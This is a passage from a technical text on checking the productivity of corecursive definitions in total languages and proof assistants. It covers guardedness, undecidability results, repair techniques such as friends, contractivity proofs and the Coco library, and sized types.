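Copatterns also keep evaluation under control. Abel compares two definitions of the Fibonacci numbers, where `zipWith (+)` adds two streams element by element. The constructor version is `fib = 0 :: 1 :: zipWith (+) fib (tail fib)`. Here `tail fib` unfolds to `1 :: zipWith (+) fib (tail fib)`, which contains `tail fib` again, so a tool that simplifies every part of an expression never finishes. The copattern version has three equations:

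```
head fib        = 0
head (tail fib) = 1
tail (tail fib) = zipWith (+) fib (tail fib)
```

No equation matches `tail fib` alone, so the tool leaves it unevaluated until another observation is applied. Checking productivity then means checking termination. Computing the head of `tail (tail fib)` requires the heads of `fib` and `tail fib`, which both take fewer observations. The plain guardedness check still rejects this definition because of `zipWith`. Abel's version passes because its types also record sizes.

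### How constructor style damages typing in Rocq

Rocq lets programmers declare codata through constructors or through observations. Its manual has recommended observations since version 8.9 because constructor-style codata breaks subject reduction, the property that evaluating a term never changes its type.

Leroy demonstrates the fault with the infinite number `omega = S omega`. It starts from a harmless lemma, which states that taking a number apart and putting it back together gives the same number:

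```
unroll : (n : Conat) -> n = (case n of O   -> O

S m -> S m)
```

Applied to `omega`, the lemma has the type `omega = (case omega of …)`. Because the `case` inspects `omega`, Rocq unfolds `omega` once and the right-hand side becomes `S omega`. So `unroll omega` is a proof of `omega = S omega`.

That proof has type `omega = S omega` but loses that type when evaluated. Evaluation turns it into the standard proof that a thing equals itself, which has type `omega = omega`. Rocq doesn't accept this as a proof of `omega = S omega`, because it unfolds `omega` only when a `case` inspects it, and no `case` does so here. If Rocq unfolded `omega` everywhere, type checking would never end, since `omega` would become `S omega`, then `S (S omega)`, and so on.

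Leroy credits the example to Eduardo Giménez's 1996 thesis and adds that it makes Rocq's consistency harder to prove but doesn't make Rocq inconsistent. Declaring codata through observations avoids the fault, but Rocq can then no longer prove that a stream s equals the stream rebuilt from its head and tail, even though every observation gives the same result on both. According to the manual, users who need this equation can add it as an axiom without causing a contradiction.

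### Two versions of the request server

Suppose the request server has to find its answer by trial and error. One version does this by pure computation. The function `try req n` tests candidate number n, and returns either `Just` an answer or `Nothing`:

```
serve = Do Read (\req -> search req 0)

search req n = case try req n of
                 Just ans -> Do (Reply ans) (\ok -> serve)
                 Nothing  -> search req (n + 1)
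```

The two definitions refer to each other, so the compiler has to check every chain of calls that leads from a definition back to itself. The call from `serve` to `search` is under the constructor that holds `Read`, and the call from `search` to `serve` is under the one that holds `Reply`. But `search` also calls itself in the last line with no constructor above the call, so the compiler rejects the program.

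Moving the search into a separate function that returns an `Answer` doesn't help. That function would have to pass the termination check for data, and it would fail because its argument n grows instead of shrinking. According to Idris' *Theorem Proving* page, a total function can call only total functions, so the server would fail the totality check too.

The other version asks the tool, and asks again if the tool fails. Here a tool result is either `Found ans` or `Failed`:

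```
serve = Do Read (\req -> retry req)

retry req = Do (Call (query req)) (\res ->
              case res of
                Found ans -> Do (Reply ans) (\ok -> serve)
                Failed    -> retry req)
```

Every self-reference is now under a `Do`, including `retry req` in the last line, which is inside the function that follows `Call`. The compiler correctly accepts the program, because the program always produces its next command after a finite amount of work. But if the tool fails every time, the program issues `Read` and then `Call` forever, and the client never gets a reply.

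A client can't tell a search that never succeeds from a tool that never succeeds, but the server's operator is better off with the version that retries the tool. Each `Call` returns control to the driver, which can count the attempts, log them or shut the server down. During a pure search, the driver has to wait until the computation ends.

The compiler can also reject a useful program and accept a useless one. It rejects the searching server even when every request has an answer among the candidates, so that the server would always reply. It accepts the retrying server, which may be useless with an unreliable tool. It would also accept a server that makes at most five calls before it replies, and that server would always reply to the client as long as the tool responds.

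### Why every check must make mistakes

A cleverer check could accept more programs than the guardedness check does, but none can give the right verdict on all of them. Endrullis, Grabmayer and Hendriks (2009), in *Complexity of Fractran and Productivity*, determined how hard the problem is. They express productivity as a statement with two quantifiers:

For every depth d, finitely many steps of evaluation produce a result that consists of constructors down to depth d.

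The class Π⁰₂ consists of statements of the form "for every d there is an n such that", followed by a condition that a program can test. Endrullis and colleagues proved that productivity is Π⁰₂-complete, meaning it belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it, because a program can translate every other question in the class into a question about productivity.

Halting needs only one quantifier: there is an n such that the program has stopped after n steps. Running a halting program for long enough therefore shows that it halts. Running a program can't settle whether it is productive, because one that has produced a million elements may never produce another, and one that has produced nothing for a year may still produce its next element. Even a machine that could decide halting could not decide productivity, because it would have to check infinitely many depths.

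The proof that productivity is this hard builds a stream from any Turing machine M. The stream starts with one 0, produces the next 0 only after M has halted on input 0, the one after that only after M has halted on input 1, and so on. It is productive exactly when M halts on every input, and logicians already knew that question to be Π⁰₂-complete. Deciding whether an ordinary function terminates on all inputs is just as hard, so adding codata to a total language doesn't introduce a harder kind of problem.

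One might suspect that only complicated programs cause trouble. Endrullis and colleagues showed that very simple ones are enough, even when the stream has only one possible element, written •. Their most striking example is a single line:

```
collatz = • :: zip2 collatz (mod6 (tail⁹ collatz))
```

`tail⁹` drops nine elements, `mod6` keeps every sixth element starting with the first, and `zip2` alternates elements from two streams. The stream is productive if and only if the Collatz conjecture holds.

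Endrullis and colleagues leave out the proof, but numbering the elements from 1 shows the connection. Element 1 is •. Even-numbered elements come from the first argument of `zip2`, so element 2 is a copy of element 1, element 4 is a copy of element 2, and in general element n is a copy of element n/2. Odd-numbered elements from 3 onwards come from the second argument, which consists of elements 10, 16, 22, 28 and so on. Element 3 is therefore a copy of element 10, element 5 is a copy of element 16, and in general element n is a copy of element 3n + 1.

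Evaluating element 3 leads to elements 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and element 1 is •. In general, evaluating element n follows the Collatz sequence of n, so the element has a value only if that sequence reaches 1. If a check accepted exactly the productive programs, compiling this one line would settle the conjecture. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematical problems, still listed the full conjecture as open in autumn 2026. A manuscript published there in September shows that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps, so at least that fraction of the stream's elements have values.

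### Why no proof system certifies every productive program

Programmers can also write a proof of productivity themselves instead of relying on an automatic check. This lets more programs through, but still not all of them. The argument uses a stream that watches a Turing machine M running on an input x:

```
watch n = if M has halted on x within n steps
            then stuck
            else 0 :: watch (n + 1)

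stuck = stuck
```

Testing whether M has halted on x within n steps takes finite time. If M never halts on x, `watch 0` is an endless stream of zeros, but if M does halt, the stream eventually gets stuck. So `watch 0` is productive exactly if M never halts on x.

Now suppose that a proof system certifies every productive program and is sound, meaning that it certifies no others. To find out whether M halts on x, a computer could run M while searching all possible proofs, in order of length, for one that certifies `watch 0`. Either M halts or the search finds a proof that it doesn't, so the computer would solve the halting problem in finite time. Since that is impossible, every sound proof system whose proofs a program can check misses some productive programs.

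If a program halts, the record of its run is a finite certificate that it halts. An endless run has no complete record, and the argument shows that no other kind of finite certificate works for every program that runs forever.

This result means only that any check must make some mistakes, and its designers can choose which kind. It doesn't show that a particular program can't be certified, since a stronger proof system may certify a stream that a weaker one can't. It also doesn't justify the guardedness check's rejection of `nats`, which has an easy proof. Designers of total languages choose to reject some good programs, because accepting a stream like `s = s` would let users prove `False`. Accordingly, Idris reports that a rejected function is "possibly not terminating".

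### Streams for which counting is enough

For a restricted kind of program, an algorithm can decide productivity without any mistakes. Endrullis and colleagues describe this kind, the pure stream format, in their 2008 paper. Its main restrictions apply to the functions that transform streams:

- A function takes elements off the front of its input streams and puts elements on the front of its output.
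- How many it takes and how many it puts there must not depend on the values of the elements.
- Its definition must not apply one stream function to the result of another. The equation for a stream itself may do so.
- Calculations on elements must terminate and must not use streams.

Under these conditions the values don't matter, and the algorithm only has to count. Two streams from the 2009 paper illustrate this. They use `even`, which keeps the elements at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, `odd`, which keeps the others, and `zip`, which alternates between two streams:

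```
J = 0 :: 1 :: even J
Z = 0 :: zip (even Z) (odd Z)
```

The first two elements of J are 0 and 1. `even J` supplies the rest, so J(2) = J(0) = 0 and J(3) = J(2) = 0. J(4) is the element at position 2 of `even J`, which is J(4) itself, so the stream stalls after 0, 1, 0, 0.

Counting the elements gives the same result. If n elements of J are available, `even J` has half as many, rounded up, and J then has two more than that. The count goes from 0 to 2, then 3, then 4. Half of 4 is 2, and adding 2 gives 4 again, so J never produces a fifth element.

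In Z, `zip` recombines the elements that `even` and `odd` separate, so n available elements yield n elements, and the 0 at the front brings the total to n + 1. The count therefore grows without end. Each element is a copy of the one before it, so Z is a stream of zeros. The guardedness check correctly rejects J, but it also rejects Z, which is productive, because in both definitions other functions stand between the constructors and the self-references.

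The 2008 paper extends the method to functions whose output depends on the values of their input elements. In one example, the function `f` replaces each 0 with three elements and each 1 with one. The algorithm assumes the worst case, in which `f` produces only one element for each element it reads, and this is enough to show that the stream `A = 0 :: f A` is productive.

This caution fails when the worst case never occurs. Zantema and Raffelsieper (2010), in *Stream Productivity by Outermost Termination*, give a small example:

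```
c = 1 :: c

f (0 :: xs) = f xs
f (1 :: xs) = 1 :: f xs
```

`f` deletes zeros, and `c` contains only ones, so `f c` produces ones forever. A method that ignores values must allow for a stream of zeros, from which `f` would produce nothing. Zantema and Raffelsieper instead add a rule that stops evaluation as soon as a `::` appears at the front. They ask whether evaluation always stops if it proceeds from the outside inwards and postpones no part forever. Existing termination provers can check this for many definitions, including `f c` once it has been slightly rewritten, which can be done automatically.

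The pure format excludes the function `head`, because it turns an element of a stream into data that other calculations can use. This feature tips the balance from decidable to Π⁰₂-complete. With `head`, a program can write an identity function on streams in two ways:

```
read  xs        = head xs :: read (tail xs)
read' (x :: xs) = x :: read' xs
```

Both `read` and `read'` return a complete stream unchanged. But `read` produces a cell at once and leaves its element for later, whereas `read'` waits until its input has a cell. With functions like `read`, the current element may depend on much later elements, as with S(6) and T(7) earlier, so counting cells no longer shows whether each cell has a value.

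The Collatz stream needs this ability to look ahead. Its `zip2` and `mod6` use `head`, so they can set up element 3 before element 10 exists. If they used pattern matching instead, the stream would stop after two elements, whether or not the conjecture is true, because the third element would need the tenth cell, which can't appear before the third.

### Programs that pass when they should not

Rejecting a productive program costs the programmer some work. Accepting an unproductive one is worse, because it removes the guarantee that the check exists to give. The hanging filter program that Watson posted is a good test case for reviewers, since all four of these definitions carried the mark `total`:

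```
testList : Inf (List Nat)
testList = Z :: (map S testList)

testList2 : Inf (List Nat)
testList2 = filter booleanpred testList

oneornot : Inf (List Nat) -> Nat
oneornot xs = length (take 1 xs)

testcode : Nat
testcode = oneornot testList2
```

`testList` contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `booleanpred` is false for every number. Evaluating `testcode` hangs because it needs the first element of the filtered list, and the filter never produces one.

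The problem is the type `Inf (List Nat)`. `List` is data, so functions on it, such as `filter`, can be total on the assumption that the list ends. Watson put `Inf` around the whole list, and Idris then accepted an infinite list. Allais called the definition of `testList` "perverse enough to trick Idris". Idris should have rejected it both because `List` is a finite type and because `map S` comes between the constructor and the self-reference.

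Allais recommended a separate type, in which `Inf` marks the tail:

```
data Colist : Type -> Type where
  Nil  : Colist a
  (::) : a -> Inf (Colist a) -> Colist a
```

Functions written for `List` don't apply to a `Colist`, and a new `filter` for it would have an unguarded self-reference. Watson couldn't reproduce the hang with Idris's own `Stream` type, which also has `Inf` on the tail. Reviewers of Idris code should therefore be suspicious of `Inf` anywhere outside a type declaration. The Idris documentation warns that the totality checker may accept functions that aren't total, and advises users not to rely on it for proofs yet.

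Agda has a subtler problem with types that mix data and codata. Such types are useful because they can limit how long a program goes without output. Altenkirch and Danielsson, in *Termination Checking in the Presence of Nested Inductive and Coinductive Types*, use stream processors as their example. With Idris's `Inf` in place of Agda's symbol, and an `eat` function that runs a processor on a stream, they look like this:

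```
data SP a b = Get (a -> SP a b)
            | Put b (Inf (SP a b))

eat (Get f)    (x :: xs) = eat (f x) xs
eat (Put y sp) xs        = y :: eat sp xs
```

`Get` reads an element and `Put` writes one. Only the part after `Put` may be infinite, so a processor can write forever but can read only finitely many elements in a row.

The simple guardedness check would reject `eat` because the self-reference in the `Get` line is not under a constructor. Agda records whether each self-reference is under a constructor of codata and also whether a finite argument has become smaller. The self-reference in the `Put` line is under `::`, and the one in the `Get` line is applied to `f x`, which is a smaller part of the finite run of `Get`s. Agda accepts the function because every path back to `eat` either produces output or uses up some of that run. An endless series of calls must therefore pass through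 the `Put` line infinitely often.

Altenkirch and Danielsson then reverse the nesting, so that codata sits inside data:

```
data Tree = Node (Colist Tree)

bad  = Node (Node Nil :: bads)
bads = bad :: bads
```

A node may have infinitely many children, but because `Tree` is data, every path down the tree should end. The second child of `bad` is `bad` itself, so one path goes down forever. Agda nevertheless accepted the definition because the self-references pass through the infinite tail of a `Colist`, and the check counted this as a guard regardless of which type it belonged to. The tail justifies only an infinite list of children, not an infinite path of descendants.

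Opinions differ on how serious this is. Altenkirch and Danielsson conjecture that Agda behaves consistently, but treats such types as if the codata were on the outside. `Tree` would then allow endless descent, although its definition suggests otherwise. They had no proof that the check was correct. Hyvernat (2019) calls Agda's check unsound for nested types in *The Size-Change Principle for Mixed Inductive and Coinductive Types*. Programmers can avoid the dispute by keeping codata on the outside and data on the inside, as stream processors do. This order also suits a server that may make only finitely many calls before each reply.

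Hyvernat's own check handles data and codata types nested in any order. It follows every path by which a definition can call itself and considers which of the types involved are data and which are codata. Hyvernat proved that every definition the check accepts is correct, but only for functions that don't take other functions as arguments. The check still rejects some correct definitions. Hyvernat also built a prototype language, chariot, around it.

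## Repairing sound programs that the check rejects

The guardedness check rejects `nats = 0 :: map suc nats`, although the definition is productive. Unfolding it a few times shows why it works:

```
map f (x :: xs) = f x :: map f xs

nats = 0 :: map suc nats
     = 0 :: map suc (0 :: map suc nats)
     = 0 :: 1 :: map suc (map suc nats)
     = 0 :: 1 :: 2 :: map suc (map suc (map suc nats))
```

`map` reads one element for each element it produces, and the 0 at the front gives it a first element to read. Every later element is one more than the element before it.

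The results of `map` alone don't guarantee this, because another function with the same results could break the program. Danielsson (2010), in *Beating the Productivity Checker Using Embedded Languages*, gives the example of a `map2` that reads two elements before it produces two:

```
map2 f (x :: y :: rest) = f x :: f y :: map2 f rest

nats2 = 0 :: map2 suc nats2
```

On a complete stream, `map` and `map2` return the same elements. But `nats2` stalls after 0, because `map2` must read the second element of `nats2` before it can produce that element. A repair must therefore either remove the function between the constructor and the self-reference or give the compiler evidence of how much input the function reads.

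### Rewriting with the state as an argument

The simplest repair is to remove `map suc` from the definition. After k elements, what remains of `nats` is `map suc` applied k times to `nats`. Only k changes from step to step, so it can become an argument. The function `from n = n :: from (n + 1)`, which the check accepts, already has this form, so the repaired definition is `nats = from 0`. To show that this defines the same stream, we prove that `map suc (from n)` equals `from (n + 1)` for every n. Both streams have the head n + 1. Their tails are `map suc (from (n + 1))` and `from (n + 2)`. Proving these equal is the same problem with n + 1 in place of n, so coinduction completes the proof. It follows that `from 0` equals `0 :: map suc (from 0)`, as the original equation requires.

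The same repair works for servers. Suppose the request server numbers its replies and doesn't need the tool. A programmer might write a server that gives its first reply the number 0, and use a function `renumber` that adds one to the number in every reply:

```
serve = Do Read                    (\req ->
        Do (Reply (0, answer req)) (\ok  ->
        renumber serve))
```

The compiler rejects this because of `renumber`. The definition is productive, but it has a second fault. After a thousand rounds, the running program is `serve` inside a thousand layers of `renumber`, and every reply has to pass through all of them. With the number as an argument, both problems disappear:

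```
serveFrom n = Do Read                    (\req ->
              Do (Reply (n, answer req)) (\ok  ->
              serveFrom (n + 1)))
```

Rewriting a program by hand depends on finding a compact description of what remains to be done. For the Fibonacci numbers, the last two values are enough. In larger programs, the rewritten code can be harder to follow than the original. Van de Noort's bachelor's thesis, *Productively recursing infinitely* (2025), compared ways to write an evaluator for a small programming language in Agda. Encoding recursion as codata made the evaluator terminate, but it also made the code less clear and harder to reason about.

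### Turning the function into a constructor

Danielsson's method keeps the original equation. `nats` would pass the check if `map` were a constructor, so the programmer defines a small language that has `map` as a constructor, writes `nats` in that language, and writes an interpreter that turns programs in the language into streams.

For `nats`, the language needs two constructors:

```
data Prog = Cons Nat (Inf Prog)
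          | Map (Nat -> Nat) Prog

natsP = Cons 0 (Map suc natsP)
```

Only constructors stand above the self-reference in `natsP`, and one of them is `Cons`, whose second part may be infinite. The compiler accepts the definition. So far, however, `natsP` is only a description of a stream. The interpreter has two parts:

```
data Cell = MkCell Nat Prog

next (Cons x p) = MkCell x p
next (Map f p)  = case next p of
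                    MkCell x q -> MkCell (f x) (Map f q)

run p = case next p of
          MkCell x q -> x :: run q

nats = run natsP
```

`next` takes a program and returns the first element of its stream and a program for the rest. It is an ordinary recursive function, and it terminates because only finitely many `Map`s can come before the next `Cons`. `run` produces the stream and calls itself directly under `::`, so it passes the guardedness check.

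The first call, `next natsP`, returns 0 and the program `Map suc natsP`. The second call runs `natsP` inside the `Map`, gets 0 again, applies `suc`, and returns 1 with the program `Map suc (Map suc natsP)`. The third returns 2 with three `Map`s, and so on.

The method doesn't accept unproductive definitions. Danielsson tries it on `bad = tail (0 :: bad)`, which never produces an element. We can easily add a constructor `Tail` to the language and write `bad` with it, but `next (Tail p)` would have to drop the first element of `p` and then find the first element of the remaining program. That program may be infinite, so the recursion has no smaller argument and nobody can complete the interpreter.

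Some definitions use `tail` safely, such as `fib = 0 :: 1 :: zipWith (+) fib (tail fib)`. To accept them, Danielsson divides the output into chunks and records in a program's type whether its current chunk already contains an element. The types then allow `tail` only if it does. With chunks of two elements, the types also reject `nats2 = 0 :: map2 suc nats2` but accept a working version that starts with both 0 and 1.

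The main drawback is speed. In the trace above, element k passes through k `Map`s, so the first 1,000 elements of `nats` take 499,500 additions, whereas `from` needs about 1,000. The slowdown is much worse for the Fibonacci numbers. With the direct definition, a lazy language stores and reuses each element, so computing element n takes a number of additions proportional to n. Danielsson's interpreter loses this sharing, and the number of additions grows exponentially. Proving anything about the resulting stream is also awkward, because every proof has to involve the interpreter.

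Danielsson therefore recommends the method more for proofs than for programs. In Agda, a proof by coinduction is a corecursive definition and has to pass the same check. Such proofs often fail because they chain equations together using transitivity (if a = b and b = c, then a = c), which is a function and not a constructor. Making transitivity a constructor solves the problem, and it doesn't matter if a proof runs slowly.

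### Registering functions as friends

The programmer has to write an embedded language for each group of problem functions. But with AmiCo, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, the programmer can register a function once and then use it in any number of definitions. *Friends with Benefits* (Blanchette, Bouzy and colleagues, 2017) calls such functions friends. A friend needs at most n elements of input to produce n elements of output. It can't use up the constructor that guards a self-reference, so it can safely appear between that constructor and the self-reference.

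`map suc` is a friend, and AmiCo can confirm this from the text of its definition. After that, the tool accepts `nats` as written. It also accepts `0 :: map suc (map suc s2)` as a definition of `s2`, the stream of even numbers, without any more work from the user. New corecursive functions can also become friends, so the tool can accept more definitions as the library grows.

AmiCo adds no new assumptions to Isabelle's logic. *Foundational Extensible Corecursion* derives the tool's underlying principle from the logic's existing rules, and Isabelle's kernel checks every definition that AmiCo constructs. A mistake in AmiCo should therefore cause a definition to fail, not introduce a contradiction.

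A function is either a friend or not, and this makes the method too strict in some cases. `tail` isn't a friend, because it needs n + 1 elements to produce n. AmiCo is right to reject `a = 1 :: tail a`, which stalls. But it also rejects this stream:

```
s3 = 0 :: 1 :: tail s3
```

Here `tail` removes one element, and the definition supplies two. Unfolding `tail s3` gives `1 :: tail s3`, so `s3` is 0 followed by ones forever. An AmiCo user can define the same stream as `0 :: ones`, but must prove separately that it satisfies the original equation.

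### Proving that the equation is contractive

A programmer can also prove productivity directly. To do this for `nats`, replace the self-reference on the right-hand side with a variable:

```
F x = 0 :: map suc x
```

A stream satisfies the equation for `nats` exactly when `F` leaves it unchanged, which makes it a fixed point of `F`. Charguéraud (2010), in *The Optimal Fixed Point Combinator*, builds on earlier work by John Matthews and others to give a general condition under which a unique fixed point exists. For streams, it amounts to this:

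> F is contractive if, for every i ≥ 1 and all streams x and y that agree on their first i − 1 elements, F x and F y agree on their first i elements.

To prove that `F` is contractive for `nats`, let x and y be streams that agree on their first i − 1 elements. `map suc` adds one to each element separately, so `map suc x` and `map suc y` also agree on their first i − 1 elements. `F` puts 0 in front of each, so `F x` and `F y` agree on their first i elements.

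To see why this is enough, apply `F` repeatedly to a stream that has nothing to do with `nats`, such as 7, 7, 7, …:

```
7, 7, 7, 7, ...
0, 8, 8, 8, ...
0, 1, 9, 9, ...
0, 1, 2, 10, ...
```

Applying the function n times to any stream gives a stream whose first n elements are those of `nats`. The function also has only one fixed point. If x and y are both fixed points, they agree on their first 0 elements, therefore on their first 1, therefore on their first 2, and so on.

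The contractivity condition correctly fails for `a = 1 :: tail a`, where the function is `F x = 1 :: tail x`. Two streams that begin 5, 6 and 5, 7 agree only on their first element. `F` turns them into streams that begin 1, 6 and 1, 7, which still agree only on the first element, but contractivity requires them to agree on the first two.

Contractivity can also justify definitions whose productivity depends on the values in a stream. For `filter`, Charguéraud measures progress by the number of output elements left to compare and the distance to the next element that passes the test. The first number falls when `filter` keeps an element, and when it drops one, the second falls while the first stays the same. The second number is defined only if a later element passes, so the theorem gives the equation for `filter` only on streams with infinitely many passing elements. The user can define `filter`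 first and supply this condition when proving something about a particular stream.

The searching server that failed the guardedness check has the same structure as `filter`. If someone proves that every request has an answer among the candidates, the number of candidates before the first success can serve as the distance.

Contractivity covers more programs than the other methods here, but the user has to write a new proof for every definition. Even `s2`, which differs from `nats` by one extra `map suc`, needs its own proof. Rocq checks these proofs the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

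The resulting definition also doesn't run inside Rocq, because Charguéraud obtains the fixed point with Hilbert's epsilon operator, an axiom that selects a value with a given property without providing a way to compute it. To get an executable program, the user tells Rocq to translate the fixed point into ordinary recursion in Haskell or OCaml. Charguéraud's experiments suggest that this gives efficient and correct programs, but he doesn't prove the translation correct.

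### Computing productivity from the parts of a definition

*Coco* (Kim, Nam and Hur, 2026) presents a Rocq library of the same name, intended to combine the generality of contractivity proofs with the convenience of friends. The library uses how much input each part of a definition needs to compute how much the whole definition needs.

The obvious way to do this is to count. A constructor supplies one element and scores +1, `map suc` scores 0, and `tail` scores −1. A definition is acceptable if its total is at least +1:

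| Definition | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `nats = 0 :: map suc nats` | 1 + 0 = 1 | accept |
| `s2 = 0 :: map suc (map suc s2)` | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | accept |
| `s3 = 0 :: 1 :: tail s3` | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | accept |
| `a = 1 :: tail a` | 1 − 1 = 0 | reject |

All four verdicts are correct. Counting breaks down once a definition uses `head` as well:

```
s4 = head s4 :: 1 :: tail s4
s5 = 0 :: head s5 :: tail s5
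```

The first element of `s4` is defined as the first element of `s4`, so it has no value. In `s5`, the first element is 0 and each later element is a copy of the one before, so `s5` is a stream of zeros. But both definitions contain two constructors as well as one `head` and one `tail`. If `head` scores 0, both total +1, and if it scores −1, both total 0. No score for `head` can make the check accept `s5` and reject `s4`, because the total doesn't depend on where each function appears in the definition.

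Counting also treats every value as if it were a stream, although `head` returns a number. Kim and colleagues instead give each type its own levels, which state how much of a value has to be known. For a stream, level n means the first n elements. For a number there are only two levels, "known" and "not needed". A pair of a number and a stream has a level for each component. A function's productivity is then a relation between levels of its output and the levels of its input that determine them:

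| Function | To determine this much output | one needs this much input |
|---|---|---|
| `tail` | n elements, n ≥ 1 | n + 1 elements |
| `head` | the number | 1 element |
| `::` | n elements, n ≥ 1 | the number in front, and n − 1 elements of the tail |
| a constant | anything | nothing |

Now replace the self-references in `s4` and `s5` with x, as in a contractivity proof, and work backwards from the output. For `s5`, the right-hand side is `0 :: head x :: tail x`. Its first element is the constant 0, which needs nothing from x. Two elements also require `head x`, and therefore one element of x. For n ≥ 3, the result includes n − 2 elements of `tail x`, which require n − 1 elements of x. For `s4`, the right-hand side is `head x :: 1 :: tail x`, and even the first element requires an element of x:

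| Elements of the result | Needed from x in `s4` | Needed from x in `s5` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| n ≥ 3 | n − 1 | n − 1 |

Coco's fixed-point theorem guarantees a unique solution if n elements of the result never need more than n − 1 elements of x. `s5` satisfies this condition in every row, while `s4` violates it only in the first row, where one element of the result needs one element of x. Coco derives these requirements by combining the relations for `::`, `head` and `tail`, then passes the remaining inequality to one of Rocq's arithmetic solvers, which proves it for `s5` but fails for `s4`.

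A function such as `map` poses a further difficulty because its own definition is corecursive. The rules for combining parts can show that `map` needs n elements to produce n only by assuming the same claim. Coco avoids this circularity by induction on the number of elements. The claim is trivial for 0 elements. If it holds for n, then producing n + 1 elements of `map f x` requires the head of x and n elements of its tail, or n + 1 elements of x in total. The user has to state the expected productivity of `map`, and Coco proves it.

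According to Kim and colleagues, the library covers most of the examples in the research literature. Once the user states the expected productivity, the library automatically handles a function that labels an infinite tree level by level with labels from a stream of streams. It also accepts a pair of functions that call each other and produce a constructor only on every second call. It can handle `filter` too, but the user must write a proof by hand.

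Because productivity is an ordinary statement in Rocq, a library function can take it as an assumption. Kim and colleagues give the example of a function that puts a list l in front of the result of an unknown stream function f. Coco accepts the definition for every f that loses fewer elements than l contains, a condition that AmiCo can't express.

Coco doesn't change Rocq's kernel, but it relies on several axioms. One makes two codata values equal if no observation distinguishes them, and another makes two functions equal if they agree on every argument. The others are a choice principle and a strong form of the excluded middle, which lets a definition branch on whether any statement is true. Definitions like `filter` need one further choice axiom. None of these is unusual in mathematics, but axioms have no code to run, so evaluation in Rocq can get stuck on them.

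Kim and colleagues concede that Coco needs more boilerplate than AmiCo. Their code for `nats` takes about twenty lines, not counting the definitions of streams and `map`. The user writes the equation once in normal notation and again as a combination of functions without variables, because Coco can't yet translate one into the other. AmiCo also requires less work for definitions that mix recursion with corecursion, since the user has to prove only that the recursive part terminates.

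### Bird's prime sieve and its faulty proof

With all these tools available, it may seem excessive to construct a formal proof for a program that visibly works. Richard Bird's prime sieve is a good argument for doing so. In outline, it reads:

```
primes     = 2 :: ([3, 4, 5, ...] \\ composites)
composites = mergeAll (map multiples primes)
```

The operation `\\` removes the elements of one sorted stream from another. `multiples p` lists the multiples of p from p² onwards, and `mergeAll` merges the resulting streams into one. Bird published the program in a 2014 textbook, with an exercise asking readers to prove it productive and a hint for the proof. Gibbons found that the hint is wrong, although the program is productive.

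The two streams feed each other in stages. While the program knows only the prime 2, it can produce the composite 4 but not 6, because the multiples of the next prime might begin with a smaller number. The 4 is enough to establish that 3 is prime, and the process continues:

| Primes known | Composites the program can then produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 4, 6, 8, 9 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | every composite up to 49 |

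Bird suggested obtaining each new set of composites by merging the previous set with the multiples of the next prime. In the second row, this means merging 4 with 9, 12, 15 and so on. But the result must also contain 6 and 8, which are in neither list because the first stage cut off the multiples of 2 after 4.

A correct proof has to recompute the composites from all the known primes at every stage. Gibbons shows by induction that the composites up to the square of the nth prime are enough to find the next prime, which then gives the composites up to its own square. Only the step of finding the next prime depends on the theorem about consecutive primes.

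`mergeAll` also implicitly assumes that the streams arrive in order of their first elements, because it outputs the head of the first stream without looking at the others. A version that compared all the heads would never produce anything, since there are infinitely many.

In 2018 a reader, Francisco Lieberich, told Gibbons about the mistake in the argument. Running the sieve could not have revealed it, because the program was correct. A proof assistant would have rejected the induction at the step from the first row to the second.

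The sieve also shows a limit of the automatic repairs. The operation `\\` can drop any number of elements, so it isn't a friend, and no fixed count describes how much it reads. Proving the sieve productive requires a theorem about prime numbers, which someone has to prove in the proof assistant or add as an axiom. Turner wanted to avoid full dependent types and hoped that, with practice, programmers would write nearly everything in forms that pass a simple check. Gibbons concludes that this goal is still some way off.

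### Which repair to choose

| Situation | Repair | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| A counter or a few stored values describe what remains | rewrite with the state as an argument | any total language |
| Many definitions use the same functions, and none reads more than it produces | register the functions as friends | Isabelle |
| A definition removes elements but supplies enough to compensate | Coco | Rocq |
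| The rejected definition is a proof, so speed doesn't matter | embedded language | Agda and others that can mix data with codata |
| Productivity depends on the values of elements | contractivity proof | Rocq, Isabelle |

Rewriting by hand is worth considerable effort for a server that will actually run, because the result is ordinary code with no interpreter and no axioms. A search that tries at most a known number of candidates needs none of the other methods, because it can count down from that number as `runFor` does. If the guardedness check keeps rejecting code throughout a program, it may be better to use a language with sized types or the later modality, where a function's type records what the check can't detect.

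## Putting sizes or delays into the types

The guardedness check rejects `nats = 0 :: map suc nats` because it can't distinguish `map` from `map2`, the version that reads two elements before it produces any. Both functions have the type `(a -> b) -> Stream a -> Stream b`. If their types also recorded how far each function reads ahead, the compiler could accept `nats` and reject `nats2`, which uses `map2`, without looking at the code of `map` or `map2`.

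Sometimes there is no code to look at. Atkey and McBride, in *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion* (2013), merge two streams with the help of an unknown function `f`:

```
merge f (x :: xs) (y :: ys) = f x y (merge f xs ys)
```

`merge` adds the streams element by element if `f x y s = (x + y) :: s`, but never produces anything if `f x y s = s`. The guardedness check rejects `merge` whatever `f` is, because the self-reference is not under a constructor. A programmer could make `f` return a number, or a non-empty list of numbers, for `merge` to put on the output stream, but that excludes some functions that would work, such as `f x y s = x :: map (+ y) s`. `f` needs a type that allows any function that uses `s` only under a constructor.

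Sized types record how deeply a program may observe a value, and the later modality records when a value becomes available.

### Sized types

In a language with sized types, `Stream i a` is the type of streams that can deliver at least i elements, and `Stream ∞ a` is the type of complete streams. The basic functions then have these types:

```
(::) : a -> Stream i a -> Stream (i + 1) a
tail : Stream (i + 1) a -> Stream i a
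map  : (a -> b) -> Stream i a -> Stream i b
```

The type of `map` records that it preserves depth: i elements of input are enough for i elements of output. *Practical Sized Typing for Coq*, an anonymous draft on adding sized types to Rocq under its former name, gives a typing rule for self-reference. For streams, it amounts to this:

If a self-reference of arbitrary size i gives a right-hand side of size i + 1, the definition is a stream of every size.

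To check `nats`, the compiler assumes `nats : Stream i Nat`. Since `map` preserves depth, `map suc nats` also has type `Stream i Nat`. Putting 0 in front gives `Stream (i + 1) Nat`, as the rule requires, so the compiler accepts the definition as written. The reasoning is the same as in a contractivity proof.

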